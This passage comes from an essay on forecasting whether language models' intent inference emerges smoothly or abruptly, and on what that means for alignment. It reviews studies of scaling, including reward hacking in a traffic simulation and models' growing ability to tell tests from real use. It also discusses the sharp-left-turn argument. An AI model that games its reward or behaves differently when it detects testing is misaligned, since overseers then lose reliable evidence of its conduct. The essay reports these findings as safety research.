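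The targets were two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The larger used about 200 times as much compute as the largest small model. All 16 small models together took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets. The forecasts were within two points on four of eight tasks, including Social IQa, which is about everyday social situations. The average error over all eight was about four points.

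This is a good record, but the tasks were favourable. Bhagia and colleagues left out WinoGrande, a pronoun test that is probably the closest of these benchmarks to intent inference, because its results were too noisy. They also took the answer text with the lowest loss as the model's choice, instead of asking the model for a letter. Small models can already beat chance in that format, but models can answer with a letter only once they reach several billion parameters. Part of the success therefore came from choosing a format in which small models' accuracy had already begun to rise.

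The second step magnifies errors in the first. At its steepest point, the S-curve changes by range × k / 4 for each unit of loss. If accuracy can rise by 75 points and k is 20, an error of 0.02 in the loss shifts the forecast there by 7.5 points. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a test on ten models in which the S-curve fitted well, but small errors in the forecast loss led to poor forecasts of accuracy. The paper proposes forecasting through a version of the benchmark with hints, which gives a signal while accuracy on the original is still at the floor.

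Researchers disagree about whether the intermediate step improves forecasts. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, their average error exceeded 30 points. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), however, reports that direct fits consistently forecast better than two-step ones. In one of its examples, the two-step curve fit the existing models more closely but failed on larger ones. The two papers used different formulas, so the choice of formula may matter more than the number of steps.

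### A shared factor across public models

A forecaster who can't afford to train a series of increasingly large models can use existing ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. A single factor, roughly a weighted average of the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three factors explained about 97%.

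Within each family, the main factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Some families got more ability from the same compute than others, but the researchers assumed that the same factor scores mean the same thing in every family. This let them use models from all the families to fit a single S-curve that predicts performance on a new task from the factor scores. A rise that looks like a jump across four models from one family can turn out to be steep but continuous when 47 models are included.

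Ruan and colleagues tried this on four tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities, two of them arithmetic. They fitted the curves to weaker models and forecast the performance of stronger ones well, far better than they could from compute alone. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts remained accurate. Few studies in this field have fixed their predictions before the test models existed.

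The method still needs a few models that have started to improve. The forecasts used models only slightly above chance, but when every available model is at chance, the S-curve could start to rise almost anywhere. Intent inference is also harder to forecast this way, because a factor built from exams, programming and mathematics would probably miss the effect of training data. In Saparina and Lapata's work, a model scored 9% or 74% on ambiguous requests depending on the training mix.

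### Fine-tuning as an early look

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the harder case, where every model so far performs at chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the rise begin in weaker models, and that with more fine-tuning data it begins in even weaker ones. If that shift is regular, a forecaster can measure it and use it to estimate where the rise will begin without fine-tuning.

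Like Du and colleagues, they measured scale by pre-training loss. They described the score as flat until the loss L falls below a value E, and rising in a straight line after that:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

They fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training, on different amounts of data D. The starting point of the rise moved according to

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

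They then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the forecast, which they checked against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

On all four tasks, Snell and colleagues' forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. That is a loose tolerance, since under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, growing from ten to a hundred billion parameters lowers the loss by only about 0.09. But many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1. Snell and colleagues could also forecast a rise only a short way ahead, from models with about a quarter of the necessary compute on MMLU and school mathematics, and about half on the other two tasks. They contrast this with the thousandfold range OpenAI reported for tasks on which small models were already improving.

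One of the method's forecasts, for the difficult programming benchmark APPS, could not be checked. All three Llama 2 models scored close to zero on it. The method predicted that scores would have begun to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, if Meta had continued to scale on the same data.

This method is probably the most promising one for the two-dog requests, because a tester can generate as many as the fine-tuning needs. It would forecast what models can do with a plain prompt. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there, and the same question is open for the 272 AmbiBench prompts.

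### Opposite trends that cancel out

An average score can also stay flat while performance on different groups of questions changes. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped MMLU's 14,042 questions by how well small models did on them and tracked each group across 56 models. As scale increased, performance on the hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The overall score stayed flat while the two trends roughly cancelled out, then jumped when performance on the easy questions stopped falling.

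One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from". Small models gave a 29% probability to the answer that would be right without the "doesn't", and 18% to the correct one. A two-dog request could work the same way. A model that learns to use the most recently mentioned weight will get better at requests where that weight belongs to the right dog and worse at requests where it doesn't.

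Wu and Lo turned this into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. They divide the questions into three groups by difficulty. Using only models below the jump, they fit one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, then average the two. They convert that average into accuracy with a straight-line fit. On MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian, the method predicted the rise better than an ordinary S-curve.

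Their test was easier than a real forecast, however. They chose the threshold after seeing the complete curve, then removed the models above it. A forecaster in the middle of a flat stretch would not know how close the jump was. They also chose the shape of each curve after seeing the pattern. For the easy questions they used a fifth-degree polynomial, which can take almost any value outside the range of the data. Sorting the questions by the small models' own answers may also create part of the pattern. As models become more confident, their lucky guesses put some questions in the easy group and their unlucky ones put others in the hard group. Sorting with half of the small models and plotting the other half would show how much of the pattern remains.

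### How often the curves hold

The successes above come from tasks that the researchers selected, so they may overstate how often forecasting works. Lourie and colleagues reviewed 46 tasks and found that only 18 improved predictably. They also found that a forecast can depend on the text used to measure loss. They compared models trained on two collections of web text. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one collection seemed to produce better models when they measured loss on web text, and the other when they measured it on programming code.

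The figure of 18 counts tasks on which scores follow a straight line once the loss has been transformed, so a task with a clean S-shaped rise counts as a failure even though another formula might forecast it. Another apparent failure was due to a narrow range of models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study but a clearer trend in another whose models covered more values of the loss. Still, a forecaster doesn't know in advance which pattern a task will follow. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a carefully chosen metric can reduce irregular scaling but cannot eliminate it.

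### Newer methods and how far they reach

Several groups have since looked for better early signals. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert-written solution and record how well the model predicts each next word. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step when given the previous ones. The researchers combine ten measures, such as how highly the model ranks the expert's word, with eight ways of weighting the words to get 80 candidate metrics. They use an early part of the training run to choose a metric for each task.

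Patel and colleagues tested their new metrics on a single training run of a 7-billion-parameter model. From the first 80,000 steps, they forecast the model's accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at 1.4 million steps, which takes about 18 times as much compute. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The new metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests, but they avoided the largest errors. On WinoGrande, their forecast was off by one point, while the forecast from loss was off by almost eight. Patel and colleagues have not shown that the method can forecast from one model size to another.

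Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to continue the curves instead of choosing a formula. The training data came from 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The researchers then gave the network the first fifth of each new run, including runs of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves, even though the researchers gave the S-curves the true future loss. This method too forecasts only the rest of a run, so the larger model must already be in training.

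*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of post-trained models to estimate, for each level of pre-training compute, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, an S-curve fitted to one period's models also described the next period's well, and the share of models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the curve. These tests covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used, so they show that the curve can be stable over time but not that it can forecast the scores of larger models. The curve also describes what the best post-training achieves, which can be far higher than a typical assistant's default performance.

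A sign inside the model that appeared before the ability did would be more useful than any of these. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studies how tiny two-layer models learn to continue a repeated sequence. To do so, a model needs one component that records which token came before each token, and another that uses these records to find an earlier match for the current token and copy what followed it. The first component forms earlier, so its appearance can warn that the ability is coming.

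Across 30 training runs with identical settings, the alarm went off a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the training time. The order in which the alarm went off across runs almost perfectly matched the order in which the ability appeared. A fall in overall loss ranked the runs equally well but came only 50 steps before the ability. Howe fixed the rule before testing it on new runs with two different set-ups, and the forecast interval contained the true time in 19 of 20 runs.

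Howe also designed a case to break the rule. In a new artificial language, the early component was useful for another purpose, so it formed even in models that could never learn to copy. The alarm went off in all ten of these models. Requiring a second signal removed the false alarms, but Howe could choose that signal only because researchers already understood how copying works. Nobody has found comparable components for intent inference. Howe's alarms also forecast when a given model will learn something, not how large a model has to be to learn it.

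### Has anyone forecast intent inference?

No published study seems to have used small models to forecast how well larger ones infer intent, detect ambiguity or seek clarification, and then checked the result. Ruis and colleagues came closest, extending a line through two model sizes to estimate the size at which models would understand implied answers as well as people do. *CondAmbigQA* (2025), a test with ambiguous questions, adds two larger models to five with 7 to 9 billion parameters and describes the results as support for scaling laws. The larger models did better, but the paper compares existing models rather than making a forecast. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) leaves the effect of model size on how well models judge ambiguity to future research.

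Patel and colleagues' approach would transfer more easily than some of the others. It could take an expert's reply to the prednisone question, "How much does your dog weigh?", and measure the probability a small model assigns to each word. But a model's default reply also depends on rewards that its developer may not have chosen yet. In the CIGAsk study, changing the reward raised the rate of asking from 9% to 87% without changing the model's size. A forecaster can reasonably hope to predict whether a future model will be able to tell that the weight is missing, but predicting whether it will ask also requires knowing how its developer will train it.

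### The missing experiment

The three views remain hard to separate because no study has varied model size, training and random seed together on requests with an unstated goal. One family of models trained for this purpose could separate them. The table gives a possible plan with six model sizes, each trained on 100 tokens per parameter, with compute calculated using the 6ND rule.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Runs with different seeds | Operations for all runs |
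|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 25 billion | 20 | 7.5 × 10^20 |
| 0.5 billion | 50 billion | 20 | 3.0 × 10^21 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 20 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 2 billion | 200 billion | 10 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 4 billion | 400 billion | 5 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| 8 billion | 800 billion | 5 | 1.9 × 10^23 |

The 80 runs would take about 2.8 × 10^23 operations, less than the 3.9 × 10^23 that Bhagia and colleagues give for the larger of their two target models. Five runs at the top sizes are few, but they can show that both success and failure occur, which a single run cannot. If 30% of runs succeed, five runs have an 83% chance of including both.

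Every base model would then get the same post-training, with the same examples in the same order. A second copy of each would get a recipe that differs only in including ambiguous requests. Testers would measure all the models before and after post-training to separate what pre-training supplies from what each recipe adds.

The test would consist of matched pairs, like the terrier and Labrador versions of the prednisone request, with one to four unstated facts. Some requests would omit the weight and be paired with a complete version, to measure whether the model detects the ambiguity and asks about it. For every request, the testers would record the pass rate over repeated samples, as in PassUntil, and the probabilities of the intended answer and the main competing answer. From these they could calculate the context effect, which is 1 for a model whose answers don't depend on which dog went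 to the vet.

The requests need to vary in difficulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, borrow a formula from educational testing that shows why:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d(θ − z)))

Here θ is the model's ability, z is the difficulty of the question and d is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Across 6,612 saved copies of models, the researchers found that θ rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If d is 4 and every question has a difficulty of 2, raising θ from 1.5 to 2.5 lifts the average score from 12% to 88%. If difficulties are instead spread evenly from 0 to 4, the same increase lifts the average from about 38% to 62%. A test made of near-identical requests can therefore produce a steep rise in scores even when θ grows steadily.

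The formula assumes that a more able model never does worse on a question, so Wu and Lo's hard questions would violate this assumption. The testers should check for such questions before relying on a single ability score. They should also try the requests on existing open models first. If even the 8-billion-parameter models scored at chance on everything, the testers would learn little about the shape of the rise.

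Before training the two largest sizes, the researchers would use each method in this section to forecast the results from the four smallest. They would publish these forecasts, each with an interval, alongside a simple forecast that nothing changes. The 4-billion-parameter models use four times as much compute as the 2-billion ones, which is about the furthest ahead that Snell and colleagues' method has forecast successfully. The 8-billion models would be a harder test because they use 16 times as much compute as the 2-billion ones. Because of Zhao and colleagues' results, each forecast should give both the share of runs that will succeed and the score of a successful run.

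The strongest evidence for the threshold view would be a context effect that stays at 1 in every base model with a loss above a certain value, then starts to grow once loss falls to that value, regardless of model size. Forecasts that extended the flat stretch would miss the rise. The fine-tuning method might predict it, but the threshold would still be real.

If the context effect instead grew steadily from the smallest models upward while the pass rate stayed near zero, the critics who attribute sharp rises to the measurement would be right about this ability. If they are right, runs of the same size should also form a single cluster, and a conversion from context effect to pass rate, fitted on the small models, should correctly forecast the large models' pass rates.

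The comparison between recipes would give strong evidence for the training view if adding ambiguous requests changed the scores more than the 32-fold increase in size did, and if the two recipes gave curves of different shapes. The base models' context effects should also predict poorly which models gain most from the training, since otherwise more of the gain would be due to size.

Runs with the same size and loss might also split into two groups, one with a context effect near 1 and the other with an effect far above 1. Individual models would then acquire the ability abruptly, but no particular size or loss would guarantee it. The best forecast would be a probability, such as a 40% chance that the next model can tell which dog the owner means.

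## What each answer means for forecasting alignment

Developers often have to decide what to let a model do before anyone can reliably estimate how likely it is to have the necessary abilities. Suppose a company is about to train a new assistant and wants it to order prednisone for an owner's terrier without asking the owner to confirm the dose. The precautions the company needs depend on whether the ability to infer what the owner wants develops gradually or suddenly with scale, and on whether an assistant that knows what the owner wants will do it.

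### If the ability grows steadily

If goal inference improves gradually, forecasters can use smaller models to anticipate what larger ones will do, and the main difficulty is choosing what to measure. The earlier calendar request succeeds only if the assistant infers four unstated facts. Suppose the odds of inferring each fact double with every generation, from 4 to 1, to 8 to 1, to 16 to 1. The chance of a fully correct reminder rises from 41% to 62% to 78%. A forecaster who tracks the odds will correctly predict 88% for the next model. One who assumes that the pass rate will keep gaining 16 points will predict 94% for that model and an impossible 110% for the one after it.

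On the same trend, reliability is still far away. If the company will accept only one wrong reminder in 1,000, the odds for each fact have to reach about 4,000 to 1, which takes ten doublings from the first model. Steady progress could therefore give the company plenty of warning and still leave it with an assistant that needs supervision for many model generations.

The metric also has to separate harmless failures from dangerous ones. An assistant that asks for the terrier's weight and one that makes one up both fail to complete the order, but only the made-up weight can hurt the dog. The company would need to track correct orders, questions and silent errors separately, because total failures can fall while silent errors rise.

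### If it appears suddenly

If the ability appears suddenly, tests of the current model reveal little about the next one, so a company should plan as if the next model will have every ability that forecasts can't rule out. A company that relied on Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method, which forecasts only a short way ahead, should increase compute by no more than two to four times between rounds of testing.

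Testing during training also helps. If an ability goes from absent to strong while training compute doubles, a developer who tests every time compute grows by 10% will get about seven results during the rise, while one who tests only finished models, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, will get at most one. But tests during training are run on a base model, so they can show that the model has an ability but not how the finished assistant will use it.

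If the new assistant turns out to be no better at unclear requests, the company will be glad it kept the confirmation step. If it is much better, it may also have become better at working out what its testers are looking for, which would make the company's other tests less trustworthy.

### If post-training decides

A change in the training recipe, like the new rewards in CIGAsk, can then make a size-based forecast outdated. A company in this position should record its rewards, data mixture and system prompts alongside its test results, and run the full set of tests on every release, even those that reuse an old base model.

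Trying each recipe on a small model first would cost less, but the results might mislead. On AmbiBench, a trial of feedback training on curie would have suggested the wrong direction for its effect on davinci. The company has to test the recipe on the base model it intends to release.

One advantage is that if a released model asks too few questions, the company may be able to correct this with more post-training instead of building another base model. A bad test result would then be more useful for finding what to fix than for predicting how the next model will behave.

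### What GPT-4 was said to show

Even an accurate forecast of how well models infer what people intend would not predict alignment, meaning whether models reliably act on those intentions. For example, models already recognise that some questions are ambiguous but don't ask for clarification. The best-known debate over what a model's understanding proves about its alignment began with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023). It challenged Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

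Barnett started from older work by Yudkowsky and Soares. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a man wishes for his mother to be further from a building, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI because the goal Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about.

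Barnett took these stories to be partly about the "value identification problem", which is how to write down a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. GPT-4 seemed to him to be on the way to solving it about as well as an ordinary person could, since it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he meant instead of what he literally said. He thought solving the problem took more than understanding human values, because an AI that understood them might still lie about them or stay silent. He accepted that GPT-4 might not care about human values, but concluded that MIRI should probably expect alignment to be easier than it once had.

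Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions, and that the complexity of those values mattered because it made this harder. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. He conceded that nobody at MIRI had foreseen GPT-4, and Bensinger had said that its early command of language changed some of their models of AI.

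Soares answered that the difficult part of specifying values was always finding goals that remain good when a powerful system pursues them as hard as it can, rather than knowing to call an ambulance for a woman in labour. People's approval is not enough to identify those goals, because an outcome can look good to people without being good.

This resembles the AmbiBench problem on a much larger scale. "Do what people value" and "do what people approve of" give the same label to nearly every example a trainer could label, just as "animal" and "outdoors" do for the duck in the canyon. We can tell which rule a model has learned only from cases where the two differ, and in those cases the human labels are wrong.

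Barnett thought Soares was underrating GPT-4's grasp of moral nuance, and asked for something people can do that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares offered one example, though he considered it only loosely relevant. He doubted that the next models, if trained only on text up to 1990, would invent the idea of pointing an AI at what people would want after careful reflection. Another critic objected that a very short program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, which nobody would count as progress on alignment. A defender replied that a language model inside the system could have all the context of the decision, which a stranger lacks.

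A year later Barnett restated his claim in terms of behavior. Language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, so he thought the old worry about systems that rigidly follow a flawed goal was misguided when applied to them. That seems right for requests like Mickey's. But Barnett's examples involve ordinary tasks under modest pressure, and his critics were worried about systems that pursue a goal much more intensely than any person could. Knowing whether models learn to infer intent gradually or suddenly cannot settle that disagreement, because both sides expect the models to understand what users intend.

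### The sharp left turn

In 2022, Soares had already given a reason to think that good behavior might not last. He predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which AI systems begin to work well in areas far from their training, much as humans, unlike chimpanzees, learned to reshape the world. In a shorter restatement, he wrote that alignment does not generalize as well as capability at that point, and that the turn would probably break many of the alignment properties a system had before.

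This claim is about the gap between two curves, so smooth scaling would not refute it. Suppose the dog owner's assistant gradually learns to handle her insurance, her bank account and her business, but its post-training covered little beyond reminders and emails. Its scores on reminders and emails could stay high while a growing share of its work was in areas where nobody had checked its behavior. Smooth growth in intent inference would rule out only a turn caused by a sudden leap in that ability.

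Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. One argument for it is that recognising a good result is usually easier than producing one, so a model's understanding of what people want could stay ahead of its ability to act. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic, and he traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people supervise it. If that diagnosis is right, good behaviour under supervision is poor evidence about how an agent will behave when it works alone for a week, and a forecast should state how much supervision it assumes.

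### Reward hacking and awareness of tests

Researchers have found that some other alignment-relevant properties change with scale in different ways. Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want, has changed abruptly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated environments using a proxy reward that differed from the true goal. In a traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys but the proxy was high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the motorway, but a larger one learned to hold its car on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic fast and left the cars behind it stuck.

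In some environments, the true reward fell sharply once the agents passed a certain level of capability, a change the researchers called a phase transition. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would have seen improvement throughout. These were small agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, not language models, so the result shows that such transitions can happen, but not at what level of capability an assistant would have one.

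Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, seems to grow more steadily. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell the two situations apart, and found that the signal grew with model size as a power law. This shows that the models contain the information, but doesn't show that it changes their behavior.

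Even so, this kind of smooth growth is not reassuring. A model that can recognise when it is being tested might ask careful questions then but guess in ordinary use, in which case a forecast of how often it asks would be accurate for tests but wrong for the dog's owner. Evaluation awareness and intent inference also both require a model to work out why someone has written a prompt, so a developer who improves one may well improve the other.

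### Whether failures become more consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what kind of mistakes remain as models improve. Suppose an assistant answers the terrier question many times. If it says 150 mg every time, it is consistently using the wrong dog's weight. If its wrong answers are scattered between 5 mg and 500 mg, there is no single mistaken aim behind them. The researchers separate the two with a standard decomposition:

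error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Incoherence can rise while a model gets better, as in this invented example:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 33% |
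| Large | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 50% |

Both kinds of error fall smoothly here, but bias falls faster. Hägele and colleagues found something similar on the hardest MMLU questions when they compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Incoherence stayed level or rose with size on those questions, although the trend was noisy, while it fell on easy ones. A forecaster who pooled all the questions could miss both trends.

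The length of a model's reasoning mattered more than its size. Across exam questions, coding tasks and safety questions, models' failures became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern. Among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning had less consistent errors, though they were about equally accurate.

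In their most relevant experiment for intent inference, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it over many steps. The two abilities improved at different rates with scale even though the task's goal was unambiguous.

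The researchers expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the result will look more like an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would count against the scenario that worries MIRI, but they acknowledge that their evidence is limited to tasks with clear targets and, they believe, rewards that matched those targets. They worry that where a reward is wrong, as in the traffic simulation, a consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. Underspecified requests are a likely source of wrong rewards, because the person grading the answer also has to guess the user's intention.

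Inconsistent failures also require tests that repeat the same request many times. If an assistant orders a dangerous dose in 2% of its attempts at a request, a test with one attempt will miss the problem 98% of the time, and even 50 attempts will miss it 36% of the time. Averaging several attempts reduces variance, and in one experiment variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. But averaging can't undo an action the agent has already taken, such as ordering the wrong tablets.

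### Smooth in compute, sudden on the calendar

A curve can be gradual when plotted against compute and still leave people little time to react. The steepness that a developer experiences is a product of two rates:

rise per month = rise per unit of progress × units of progress per month

If the pace of progress doubles, every rise takes half as long. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gave evidence that this has been happening at one leading company. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

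The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores. The central figure is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica reports a wider range from other analyses of the benchmarks (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The table shows what these figures would mean for an ability that took 12 months to rise at the old pace.

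| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Length of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1 times | 10.9 months |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times | 8.6 months |
| Central | 1.9 times | 6.3 months |
| Highest | 2.9 times | 4.1 months |

A company that tests every three months would get about four results during the rise at the old pace and two at the central estimate. If the pace also kept doubling every year, the first year's worth of progress would take about nine months and the fourth would take about three and a half months.

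METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. If better methods produce more ability from the same compute, a forecast based on compute alone and fitted to last year's models will predict that an ability arrives later than it does. Forecasters would have to refit the curve as methods change, or predict the ability from a measure such as loss or a general ability score and separately forecast how fast that measure will improve.

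The familiar dispute about jumps also applies to this evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest line of models, with an unchanged pace otherwise. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and suspects both a jump at Mythos and a pace afterward about 1.6 times the earlier one. The difference matters for forecasting because a jump may not happen again, whereas a faster pace means each later rise takes less time.

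None of these figures measures intent inference. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, not underspecified requests. Progress on intent inference might have sped up just as much, or it might lag because researchers find intent inference harder to score and so harder to improve. In a separate study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that even the capabilities METR concentrates on are getting harder to measure.

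The pace could also fall. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the improvement of its models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Forecasting calendar dates therefore requires an assumption about what companies and governments will choose to do, which cannot be derived from a scaling curve.

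### Thresholds that depend on a forecast

Some developers promise to take extra precautions when their models reach a stated level of capability. If abilities can rise between one test and the next, a company that waits to observe that level may act too late. Anthropic recently declared that it had met one of its thresholds, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 stock-market filing in which the company attributed this decision to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed in current ones.

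The day before, Anthropic had said in its documentation for the new Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. This roughly fits the threshold view, under which a company that can't tell what its next model will do should act on the forecast instead of waiting for the test.

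Waiting for clear evidence has already caused disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Reviewing the company's previous report, METR (2026) had objected that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. METR also criticised that report's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research at an earlier stage. If progress is twice as fast as before, a company that recognises a change four months late has missed about eight months of progress at the old pace.

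If a threshold depends on expectations, outsiders have to trust the forecast. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. A company could reduce this problem by recording its forecasts with an outside evaluator before training and letting the evaluator publish how accurate they were.

The same approach would work for the prednisone order. Suppose the company will drop the confirmation step only if the rate of silent dosing errors stays below one in 1,000. The current assistant's rate is one in 2,000, but the company is changing the post-training recipe, so the forecast for its successor ranges from one in 10,000 to one in 200. A rule based on the observed rate would let the successor order tablets unsupervised from its first day, whereas one based on the forecast would still require the owner's confirmation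 until the company had tested the new model.
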